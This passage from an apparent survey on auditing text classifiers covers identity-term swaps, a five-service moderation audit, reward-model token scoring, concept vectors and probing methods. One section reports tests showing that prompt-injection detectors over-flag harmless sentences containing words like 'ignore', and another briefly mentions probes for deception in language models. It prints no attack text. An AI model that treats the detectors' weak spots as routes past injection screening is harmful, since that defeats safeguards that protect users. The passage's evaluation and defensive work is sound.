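The distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The paper describes this as roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels being open to change, which is a little too high. Suppose the classifier flags 100 comments before the swap and 100 after it, and 75 comments are flagged both times. The distance is 1 − 75/125 = 0.40, but only 25 of the original 100 comments have lost the label.

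Scores that were already high moved less, with a correlation of −0.48 between a comment's original score and the size of the change. An auditor who swaps terms only in abusive comments will therefore tend to underestimate how much the terms affect the scores of harmless ones.

Sometimes a swap should change the score, as in Prabhakaran and colleagues' example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". The same is true of some swaps between groups of people. "It was a mistake to let women vote" repeats an old argument against women's rights, while the same sentence about men sounds more like a joke, so a classifier may be right to score them differently. Averaging over varied comments reduces the effect of such cases only if they are uncommon in the auditor's texts.

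### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used swaps alongside error rates and SHAP to audit five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They could see only the services' outputs. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results describe the services as they were then.

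The audit covered texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people, and women. The texts came from four existing human-labeled datasets, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The Civil Comments texts are fairly long, while HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply a stereotype. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate, but a language model wrote much of it.

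The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
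| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2* |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

\* The paper also reports an accuracy of 70.3% here, which would imply that the service missed about 54%.

The Civil Comments results probably overstate the classifiers' performance, because Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments whose raters all agreed. Some of the other errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

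Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful and the other 200 were harmless. It therefore flagged at least 185 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of at least 92.5%. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because the pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Error rates alone can't show that a group's name causes the errors. The harmless texts about one group may be harder to judge than those about another, or the human labels may be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues therefore made 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group. They swapped these terms in 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

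Terms for most of the marginalised groups raised the score, though often only slightly. The increase was largest for terms for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared with every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category, so a group average can hide a large effect from one term. Latinx terms usually scored slightly lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful sentences, where the rest of the text had already raised the score. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

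The audit had too few examples to support a conclusion about disabled people. None of the sentences it took from the templates covered disability, and HateXplain supplied only a few that did. As with the ready-made word list in *NLPGuard*, readers can easily mistake missing terms for evidence that the classifier has no problem.

Given the high error rates of Google's service, Hartmann and colleagues expected swaps to show a large gap for Muslim terms, but they didn't find one. They suggest that the service may respond to related words, such as "Islam", instead. Another possible explanation is that the service adds as much to the score for "Christian" as for "Muslim". A swap measures only the difference between two terms, so the gap would then be zero even if the service flagged nearly every sentence that mentions a religion. The SHAP results give this some support, since "christians" and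 "mormon" were among the words that contributed most to the service's false positives. Swapping "Muslim" for a non-religious word like "tall" could show which explanation is right.

Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on the ToxiGen and HateXplain texts that the services misclassified, which took more than a million queries. Identity terms were prominent in the false positives and made up 26 of the top 50 words for Google's service. In hateful texts that the services missed, words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. Because they ran SHAP only on errors, the results can't show how often the same words contributed to correct decisions.

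Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 missed texts, with the word scores shown. In 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's, a neutral sentence seemed to have been flagged just because it named a group. Other false positives included factual descriptions, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argued against hate. The two readers thought that 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all, so some of the errors are in the human labels.

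Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely heavily on identity terms. The evidence is strongest for "gay", where the swaps and the word scores agree. It is weaker for terms for groups such as Latinx and Asian people, which had little effect or lowered the score.

### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

The terms don't have to name groups of people. Some classifiers are meant to detect prompt injection, which is text planted to make a language model depart from its instructions. Words like "ignore" are common in such text, but also in ordinary requests, as when a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning.

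Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to find out whether detectors react to the words alone. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and in a collection of malicious ones, then looked for words that ranked much higher in the malicious collection. A language model and three people with security expertise cut the list to 113 words. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of the words. People checked that all the sentences were harmless, so every flag is a false positive.

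In 2024, a detector from ProtectAI flagged 24% of the NotInject sentences with one such word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. It flagged 14% of other harmless texts, so the words probably account for much of the difference. Meta's PromptGuard flagged over 99% of the NotInject sentences, but it also flagged 73% of the other harmless texts, so most of its false positives on NotInject would probably have occurred without the words. An auditor who ran only NotInject would have missed this and might have concluded that PromptGuard reacted much more strongly to the words than ProtectAI's detector did.

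Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran the same test on eight general safety classifiers, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. These look for unsafe content of many kinds and don't specialise in prompt injection. Their false-positive rates were much lower:

| Classifier | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
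| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lek and colleagues note that several of the classifiers flag more sentences when the sentences contain more of the words. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from 2 sentences to 12, is clearly too large to be chance. Qwen3Guard's was from 0 to 4. But Li and Liu count more technical queries among the sentences with three of the words (41) than among those with one (16), so some of the increase could be a reaction to technical subjects.

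The lower rates don't show that prompt-injection detectors have improved since 2024, because these classifiers are designed for a different task. A classifier can also pass a test of only harmless sentences by flagging almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 also flagged just one of the 339 sentences in Li and Liu's original test, but it caught only 28% of the malicious texts.

Li and Liu also searched a detector of their own more thoroughly, giving it every token in its vocabulary (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so they treated any token that the detector flagged as a sign of bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and retrained the detector with them. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of malicious texts it caught rose from 76% to 77%.

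### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of exhaustive search on reward models. A reward model gives a response to a question a score rather than a yes/no label. It learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and developers then use its scores to train chatbots. Calling its score "human preference" raises the same doubts as calling a classifier's score "toxicity".

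They chose ten open reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They gave each one the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so nobody had to choose which terms to test. This meant about 256,000 answers for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for a Llama-based one.

Most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones, but the high-scoring tokens differed a good deal between models. For example, of two small models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one ranked several versions of "love" near the top, while the Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code.

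Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which is odd for a measure of preference. Christian and colleagues found this in eight of the ten models. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the effect, but it remained clear in five models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

Rewording the question tested whether the scores reflected the words' meaning. Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference. Changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but the ranking did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly under both "greatest" and "worst", and a few non-committal answers, such as "depends", scored well under both. The score seems to combine how well a word answers the question with how acceptable it is as an answer to any question.

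The most troubling result concerns identity terms. In the small Llama-based model, "homosexuals" ranked second from last, above only a piece of code. In the small Gemma-based model, "blacks" was among the 22 lowest-ranked tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to be harmless, since identity terms often occur in the responses that people reject.

But "pathologist" had exactly the same score as "blacks", and the model was presumably not trained to avoid pathologists. Any plural noun for a group of people is a strange answer to the question, so the auditor needs to compare "blacks" with other such nouns. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd out of some 7,500 items on the website, but 6,591st on average in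 the models. The volunteers aren't a representative sample and they also saw pictures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

A separate search for two- and three-token answers, using the small Gemma-based model, found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that had learned to treat Jewish people as bad should have given the word a high score as an answer to "worst". Low scores on both questions fit better with a model that has learned to avoid the word.

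Even a complete search of single words is a narrow test, because developers use reward models to score whole responses. A model that gives "homosexuals" a very low score as a one-word answer may not penalize the word in a paragraph about marriage law. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally test most of their findings on longer answers.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the same group (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference between "love" and "freedom" again, with more words and more questions. They used word lists that psychologists had already validated, including one of 263 words about either individual achievement, such as "success", or relationships, such as "friends". They tried 54 wordings of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

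Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. Both differences reversed with the negative wordings, as one would expect if the models differ in what they value. On a second list, the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse. Whichever family ranked them higher as good things also ranked them higher as bad things. An auditor who used only positive wordings would have interpreted these as differences in values too.

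Christian and colleagues found the same split between achievement and relationships in the Gemma and Llama language models before anyone had trained them on human preferences. The split also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data. So part of what these scores encode comes from the text Google and Meta used to build the original models, rather than from the people whose preferences the scores are supposed to represent.

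## Does the label respond to an idea or only to particular words?

Swapping words can show how a classifier treats "Muslim" or "disgusting", but people can express the same idea in many ways. "They make my skin crawl" expresses disgust, although none of its words would stand out in a word ranking. To find out whether a "toxic" label responds to disgust in general, an auditor can look for disgust in the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when scoring a text.

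### Turning an idea into a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". They used it on image classifiers, for instance to test how much the label "zebra" depends on stripes. To use it on a toxicity classifier, an auditor:

1. collects texts that express the concept, such as disgust, and a set of random texts;
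2. runs both sets through the classifier and records the activations at one layer;
3. fits a linear separator, a flat boundary that puts as many of the concept texts as possible on one side and the random texts on the other;
4. takes the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept texts, as the concept vector v;
5. measures, for many other texts, how fast the "toxic" score changes as the activations move slightly in that direction.

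The rate in the last step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of activations for text x, h is the part of the classifier that turns activations into a score, and ∇h is the gradient of h. Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one text is (0.5, −0.1). Then S is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Because S is positive, moving this text's activations slightly towards disgust raises its toxicity score.

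Two measures summarise S over a whole collection of texts:

direction = (number of texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

magnitude = (sum of S(x) over texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

Suppose one classifier gives four texts S values of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and a second gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.4. The direction is 0.75 for both, but the magnitude is 0.02 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Kim and colleagues used only the direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies how attackers can mislead tools like TCAV, used an earlier version of the magnitude that averages all the S values, including negative ones.

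The separator always produces a vector, even if the "concept" examples are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit it many times, typically 500, with different random examples, and reject a concept if its average direction score doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, dots seemed to matter for "zebra", but the result failed this test.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose cues they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the picture, and made the captions wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then measured how far each network had relied on the captions by testing its accuracy on pictures without them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. However, a caption is a much easier concept to isolate than disgust in a comment.

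### Is negative emotion enough for "toxic"?

A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept gets the label, and globally necessary if every text with the label has the concept. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) points out that negative emotion is neither globally sufficient nor globally necessary for abuse. An offensive joke may contain no negative emotion words, while "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains one and is harmless.

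Negative emotion is still a relevant cue, unlike the "Posting" header in the newsgroup classifier. For example, "I know these people. They are disgusting" may stop being abusive if another word replaces "disgusting". The problem arises when a classifier treats negative emotion as enough on its own and ignores the context, which Nejadgholi and colleagues call false global sufficiency. Such a classifier could flag people who describe discrimination against themselves, because they often need negative words to do so.

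To test for this, they needed abusive sentences and harmless sentences that contained the concept. They took these from *HateCheck*, a test suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built after interviewing 21 staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several staff worried that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it. HateCheck has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, 18 for hateful content and 11 for harmless content. The harmless cases differ only slightly from hateful ones.

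One test contains hateful sentences like "[group] are disgusting", and another contains replies like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Perspective classified 96% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 18% of the replies. SiftNinja, another commercial service, classified 79% of the replies correctly but missed all the hateful sentences.

Nejadgholi and colleagues ran 140 sentences of each kind through three RoBERTa-based classifiers, which they named after their training data. "Jigsaw" was trained on Wikipedia and Civil Comments data, "Civil Comments" on Civil Comments data alone, and "TweetEval" on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensive language. The Civil Comments model was also trained to give fair results across identity groups.

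For each classifier, they plotted accuracy against every possible threshold and calculated

false sufficiency = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve)

This area is not the AUC used elsewhere for ranking. When half the sentences are abusive, the formula simplifies to

0.5 − (average score of abusive sentences − average score of harmless ones) / 2

The results were 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. This means the Jigsaw classifier scored the abusive sentences about 0.20 higher than the harmless ones on average, the Civil Comments classifier about 0.18 higher, and the TweetEval classifier no higher. All three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds. This rules out another way to get 0.50, which is to give every sentence a low score such as 0.1 without relying on negative emotion.

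### Did the concept vectors give the same ranking?

Writing a test set for every concept is slow, so Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether TCAV could replace these sets. They made concept examples by inserting more than 360 words for disgust or anger into "[protected group] are [word]", and used random tweets as the comparison set. They measured S on 2,000 tweets. Figures in brackets are averages for random concepts.

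| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |

Magnitude ranks the classifiers in the same order as the test sentences, but direction doesn't, because Jigsaw and TweetEval have the same direction score. The agreement on magnitude is weak evidence, since two rankings of three classifiers match by chance one time in six, and Civil Comments and Jigsaw differ by only 0.01 on both measures. The solid result is that both methods rank TweetEval worst.

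A second experiment tested each emotion separately and used groups such as teachers and Canadians instead of protected groups. For each emotion, Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences, and made concept examples from the template "They are [word]". Each cell gives the false sufficiency, followed by the magnitude.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
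| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |
| Civil Comments | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |

TweetEval is again the worst on both measures for every emotion. Jigsaw has lower false sufficiency than Civil Comments for every emotion but a higher magnitude, so the two measures now rank this pair in opposite orders. For anger, TweetEval and Civil Comments score almost the same on the test sentences (0.36 and 0.35), but their magnitudes differ by a factor of eight. Nejadgholi and colleagues say the two methods give similar conclusions, which is true for TweetEval but not for the other two.

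The test sentences may partly explain this result. In HateCheck, "disgusting" appears in both the abusive and the harmless sentences, so a classifier has to use the context to tell them apart. In the new set, an abusive sentence calls a group "abhorrent", while a harmless one says that a group was "infuriated by the injustice". A classifier could separate these by reacting to particular words, in which case its low false sufficiency would be weak evidence that it used the context.

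The concept vectors have a similar weakness. The concept examples were all short sentences with the same pattern, while the random examples were tweets. In the experiment with protected groups, the vector could partly represent the mention of a group, or just the sentence pattern. Kim and colleagues offer a remedy, the relative concept vector, which separates two concepts from each other instead of one concept from random examples. If one set contained sentences like "Muslims are disgusting" and the other contained sentences like "Muslims are tall", neither the group nor the pattern could explain the difference between the sets.

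Magnitudes are also hard to compare between classifiers. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by ten and dividing the weights that follow by ten would leave every text's score unchanged but make S ten times smaller. Comparing each concept with random concepts in the same classifier helps. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against using the measures as absolute scores and warn that a classifier that passes the test may still have flaws.

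*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten languages and keeps the tests in which someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. *LIBERTy* (2026) is a benchmark that uses counterfactuals to check concept-based explanations of language models, which would be a stronger test than agreement on three classifiers.

### A property can be readable without being used

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as its tense or whether it mentions a religion. Researchers have built probes for deception in language models. The separator in TCAV is a simple probe, but TCAV goes on to measure how the direction affects the label, while ordinary probing measures only the probe's accuracy.

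Suppose a probe can tell from a toxicity classifier's activations, with 98% accuracy, whether a comment mentions Islam. The classifier still may not use religion to judge toxicity, because these classifiers start from general language models, which represent many properties of text that have nothing to do with toxicity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as the method's main limitation, because the probe finds a correlation between the activations and the property but doesn't show that the property affects the model's output.

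*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested models trained on data in which a property, such as tense, was the same in every example and so couldn't help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models that needed it.

A probe can also learn the property by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can only learn this control task by memorising the words. They defined

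selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes would have seemed equally informative from their real-task scores alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still defines selectivity this way.

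Belinkov notes that random labels for words don't carry over easily to properties of whole texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to adapt the idea. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. An auditor who suspected that a toxicity probe was detecting length could train a control probe on labels shuffled among comments of equal length.

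Control tasks show whether the information comes from the model or the probe, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and measured the damage. They trained a linear probe, found the direction w (with length 1) that it relied on, and deleted that direction from every list of activations:

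a′ = a − (a · w)w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. Deleting any directions may harm a model, so for comparison they deleted the same number of random ones. Their model was BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any deletion. All the figures below are percentages.

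| Property | Most common value | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance, while removing part-of-speech information hurt it a great deal. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

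The finding about phrases also depends on the task. In the table's results, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so the model may make slight use of phrase starts after all.

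Removal can also make a classifier seem to use a concept that it ignores. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probe is likely to pick up features that merely correlate with the concept it is meant to detect. If most training comments that mention Islam are hostile, a probe for Islam will partly learn hostility. Removing the probe's direction would then lower toxicity scores even if the classifier ignored religion. An auditor can reduce this risk by training the probe on comments that are equally likely to be hostile whether or not they mention Islam.

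*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise ways of deleting a property. LEACE removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the property, while changing the activations as little as possible. In the example above, it would still remove some hostility, because hostility helps to predict the mention. LEACE also needs a property that can be absent. *LIBERTy* applies it to medical symptoms but not to gender or occupation, which change from one value to another. By the same reasoning, an auditor could remove "mentions a religion", but would need to swap "Christian" and "Muslim" to compare them.

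### When the name of a concept is wrong

In all these tests, a person chooses the concept first. Some newer methods let a model form its own concepts and name them afterwards, and the names can be wrong.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) added small modules to each layer of a language model. In their toxicity classifier, which they trained on Civil Comments, each module turns the layer's activations into 40 numbers, and the classifier calculates its labels from these numbers alone. It performed almost as well as an ordinary version (AUC 0.971 versus 0.973). The method isn't purely post hoc, because the modules are part of the trained classifier, but the numbers get their names after training. To name each number, the researchers collected the phrases and comments that changed it most, then had two language models propose names and a third choose between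 them.

They then checked 100 names for each of three classifiers. Automated auditors saw each name with its phrases and examples, and rated how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. They did this in three rounds, and the majority verdict decided whether a name passed. Under the strict standard, 68% of the names passed for news topics, 65% for emotions and 62% for toxicity. Agreement between rounds was also lowest for toxicity. Language models had also written the names, so the auditors may miss the same errors the writers did, and the true pass rates could be lower.

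Some of the rejected names were too broad or too narrow. The concept named "Oil" also covered welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse. Other names were wrong, such as "Politics" for a concept whose main evidence was about sport and injuries. The most worrying name, from the toxicity classifier, included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", so an auditor who read only the names could report a religious bias. The evidence was mostly crude sexual language, and comments about identity appeared mainly at the opposite end of the scale.

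Ranjbar and colleagues tested separately whether the classifier used its concepts. For comments it had correctly labelled toxic, they zeroed the concepts that contributed most, and the probability of "toxic" fell by 0.35 on average. Zeroing the same number of random concepts lowered it by only 0.003. This contrast slightly exaggerates the evidence, because they chose the targeted concepts for their large contributions and most of the random ones were probably inactive. Still, a fall of 0.35 shows that the classifier relies on the concepts it exposes.

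This test checks whether the classifier uses a concept, and a separate audit is needed to check whether the concept's name is right. For the concept with "Anti-Muslim sentiment" in its name, an auditor could write some new comments that are hostile to Muslims but not crude, and others that are crude but don't mention religion, then see which ones change the concept's score.

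## Can an audit find cues and meanings that nobody suspected?

Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" or building a concept vector for disgust can't reveal a cue that the auditor hasn't thought of, because the auditor must first suspect that religion or disgust matters. An auditor can score every token in a vocabulary without suspecting any particular cue, but this covers only single words. Explanations also often fail to reveal a planted cue to people who aren't looking for it.

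Two recent methods try to avoid relying on the auditor's guesses. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what a label means from a classifier's outputs. UNMASK has a language model propose cues, then tests whether the classifier uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK to compare BERT and RoBERTa.

### Reconstructing a label from its outputs

Suppose a website runs a classifier that returns only "0" or "1", and nobody outside the company knows what the numbers mean. Label Forensics is for an auditor in this situation, who can send in sentences and read the labels but has no documentation or access to the model's internals.

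The method first collects sentences for each label. It works through WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, starting with the most general. A language model writes a sentence for each word, and the method groups the sentences by the label the classifier gives them. Few of these sentences get a label like "jailbreak", which is for attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, so Du and colleagues fill such groups by adding related words, paraphrases and an existing collection of harmful text.

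The next step measures how firmly each sentence belongs to its label. An encoder turns the sentence into numbers, the method adds random noise to them, and a decoder turns the result back into a sentence, which is usually a paraphrase of the original. The more noise there is, the more likely the label is to change. The sampling radius is

radius(s) = the largest noise level at which at least 70% of the altered sentences keep the label of s

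The 70% is adjustable. The method finds the radius by trial, raising the noise when enough labels stay the same and lowering it when too few do. A sentence with a small radius is close to the boundary with another label.

The method then picks representative sentences by giving each candidate a score:

score(s) = radius(s) + λ × cos(z, c) + γ × [1 − max cos(z, c′)]

Here z is a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning, c is the average of these lists for all candidates with the same label, and c′ is the average for another label. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A sentence therefore scores well if it keeps its label under heavy noise, resembles the other candidates for its label, and doesn't resemble those for any other label. The weights λ and γ set how much the last two conditions count.

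Finally, a language model reads the highest-scoring sentences and suggests short names for the label. An entailment model then checks whether each name follows from each sentence. The best name is the one that follows from the most sentences.

### What 92% consistency measures

Du and colleagues tried this on five public classifiers with 18 labels in total. For each label, they generated 100 new sentences from the reconstruction and counted how many the classifier assigned to that label. The average was 86.6% for sentiment, 91.1% for emotion, 92.0% for jailbreaks, 95.5% for toxicity and 96.0% for spam, or 92.24% across the five classifiers.

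This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the reconstructions capture what the labels mean, because the classifier's own output selected the starting sentences and the radius already builds in a match rate of about 70%. A classifier might, for example, give the label "1" to any sentence of more than ten words. The method would collect long sentences for "1", their paraphrases would mostly be long too, and consistency would be high. The language model would then look for a shared meaning and might name the label "travel" or "effort", and nothing in the process would reveal that the label was about length.

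Consistency is the share of reconstructed sentences that get the label. An auditor looking for unsuspected cues also needs coverage, the share of texts with the label that resemble something in the reconstruction. Du and colleagues want both, and their stated goal rewards a wide spread of sentences. But the score they use to pick sentences has no term for spread, and its middle term favours sentences close to the average. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 950 hostile candidates and 50 harmless ones that mention gay people. The average will mostly reflect hostility, so the 50 harmless sentences that would expose the classifier's shortcut will tend to score lower and may never reach the auditor.

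A further check divides the distance between the labels' averages by the distance of each label's sentences from their own average. Du and colleagues read any ratio above 1 as a sign of meaningful structure. Every classifier's ratio was above 1, though the sentiment classifier's was only 1.07 on one of the two measures of meaning. A ratio above 1 is weak evidence, because each sentence is included in its own group's average and pulls that average towards it, so even small groups of unrelated sentences can have a ratio above 1.

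An auditor could measure coverage by collecting real texts the classifier labelled toxic and counting how many are close to a representative sentence. The rest would be a good place to look for cues the reconstruction missed.

### Names that fit too loosely

The names are the part of the result that an auditor would actually read. Some are very good, and others would be hard to use:

| Classifier | Label | Inferred names |
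|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Emotion | Neutral | standards, balance |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Spam | Not spam | brightness, cleanliness |
| Spam | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak | Clean prompt | brightness, relaxation |
| Jailbreak | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic | responsibility, health |
| Toxicity | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

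Nobody who read "brightness, cleanliness" would guess that the label means "not spam", partly because "not spam" has no theme and covers everything from invoices to birthday wishes. The test sentences are also nothing like the emails and text messages that the spam classifier was trained on. The classifier still has to label a sentence about a clean kitchen, and the name describes the sentences it labeled "not spam".

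The entailment check doesn't catch this, because it tests a name only against sentences with the label it is supposed to describe. "Irrationality" came up for both spam and toxicity, and "brightness" for both non-spam and clean prompts, so these names may describe unpleasant and pleasant sentences in general. Subtracting the share of the other label's sentences that fit the name would at least remove names that fit both labels.

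An odd name can also be a real discovery. "Theft, fraud" is a strange summary of very negative sentiment, because a report of a theft needn't express any opinion. The classifier may be treating the topic of crime as a complaint. Du and colleagues don't follow this up, but an auditor could compare the classifier's outputs for "The museum reported a theft" and "The museum reported a loan". The auditor would then be using the method to find hypotheses and other tests to check them.

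### A classifier without documentation

The most realistic test used a two-label classifier from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 106,000 text classifiers. The classifier's uploader had not described the task, the data or the labels. Du and colleagues found that sentences with label 0 were mostly critical, such as one about a company policy that was "quite nasty to employees", while those with label 1 were mostly favourable, such as one about a surprisingly delicious meal. They concluded that the classifier detects sentiment.

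To confirm this, they compared its reconstructed labels with those of the five known classifiers. The table shows the closest label from each classifier, with the cosine similarity.

| Known classifier | Closest to label 0 | Closest to label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Very negative, 0.36 | Very positive, 0.32 |
| Spam | Not spam, 0.31 | Not spam, 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic, 0.28 | Non-toxic, 0.23 |
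| Jailbreak | Clean prompt, 0.16 | Jailbreak, 0.25 |
| Emotion | Sadness, 0.15 | Anger, 0.28 |

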